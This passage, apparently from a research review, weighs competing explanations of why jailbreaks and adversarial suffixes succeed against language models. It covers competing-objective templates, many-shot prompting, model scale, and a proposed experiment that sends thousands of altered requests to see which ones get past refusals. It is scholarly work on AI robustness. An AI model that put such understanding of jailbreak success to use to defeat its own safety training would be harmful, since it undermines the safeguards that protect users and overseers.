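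The account from gaps in safety training best predicts jailbreaks themselves. It predicted that attacks based on competing objectives would keep working as models grew, and the templates did keep working. It also predicted that new abilities would create new weaknesses unless safety kept up with capability, and larger models' faster learning from examples is a clear case of such a weakness. It did not predict that larger safety-trained models would resist suffixes better. Howe and colleagues' explanation, that larger models learn more from the same safety examples, would be a sensible addition to the account.

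The brittle-patterns account works best for models without safety training. It predicted that larger models trained in the ordinary way would stay vulnerable, and it is compatible with different trends on different tasks because the useful patterns differ between data sets. It also implies that removing brittle patterns should make a classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, but Howe and colleagues found that accuracy usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. The shared-dimensions account has the same difficulty, since a model should lose some of its features as it becomes more robust. These results don't rule out either account, because the models may have found better patterns or had capacity to spare, and some of the tasks were easy.

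These results don't test the near-linearity and shared-dimensions explanations well, because neither predicts enough about model size. The near-linearity explanation does predict that attackers gain control with each token they choose, but the suffix experiments varied how long the attacker searched rather than the suffix's length. Many-shot prompts vary in length, but the attacker doesn't choose each token to push the model in a particular direction.

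Repeated attempts could still help researchers choose between the explanations if they predicted each request's difficulty in advance. For each plain request, they could measure how strongly it activates the refusal signal, how unfamiliar its wording is compared with the safety training, and how many patterns it shares with requests the model answers. They could then send thousands of altered versions of each request and see which measurement best predicted its success rate.
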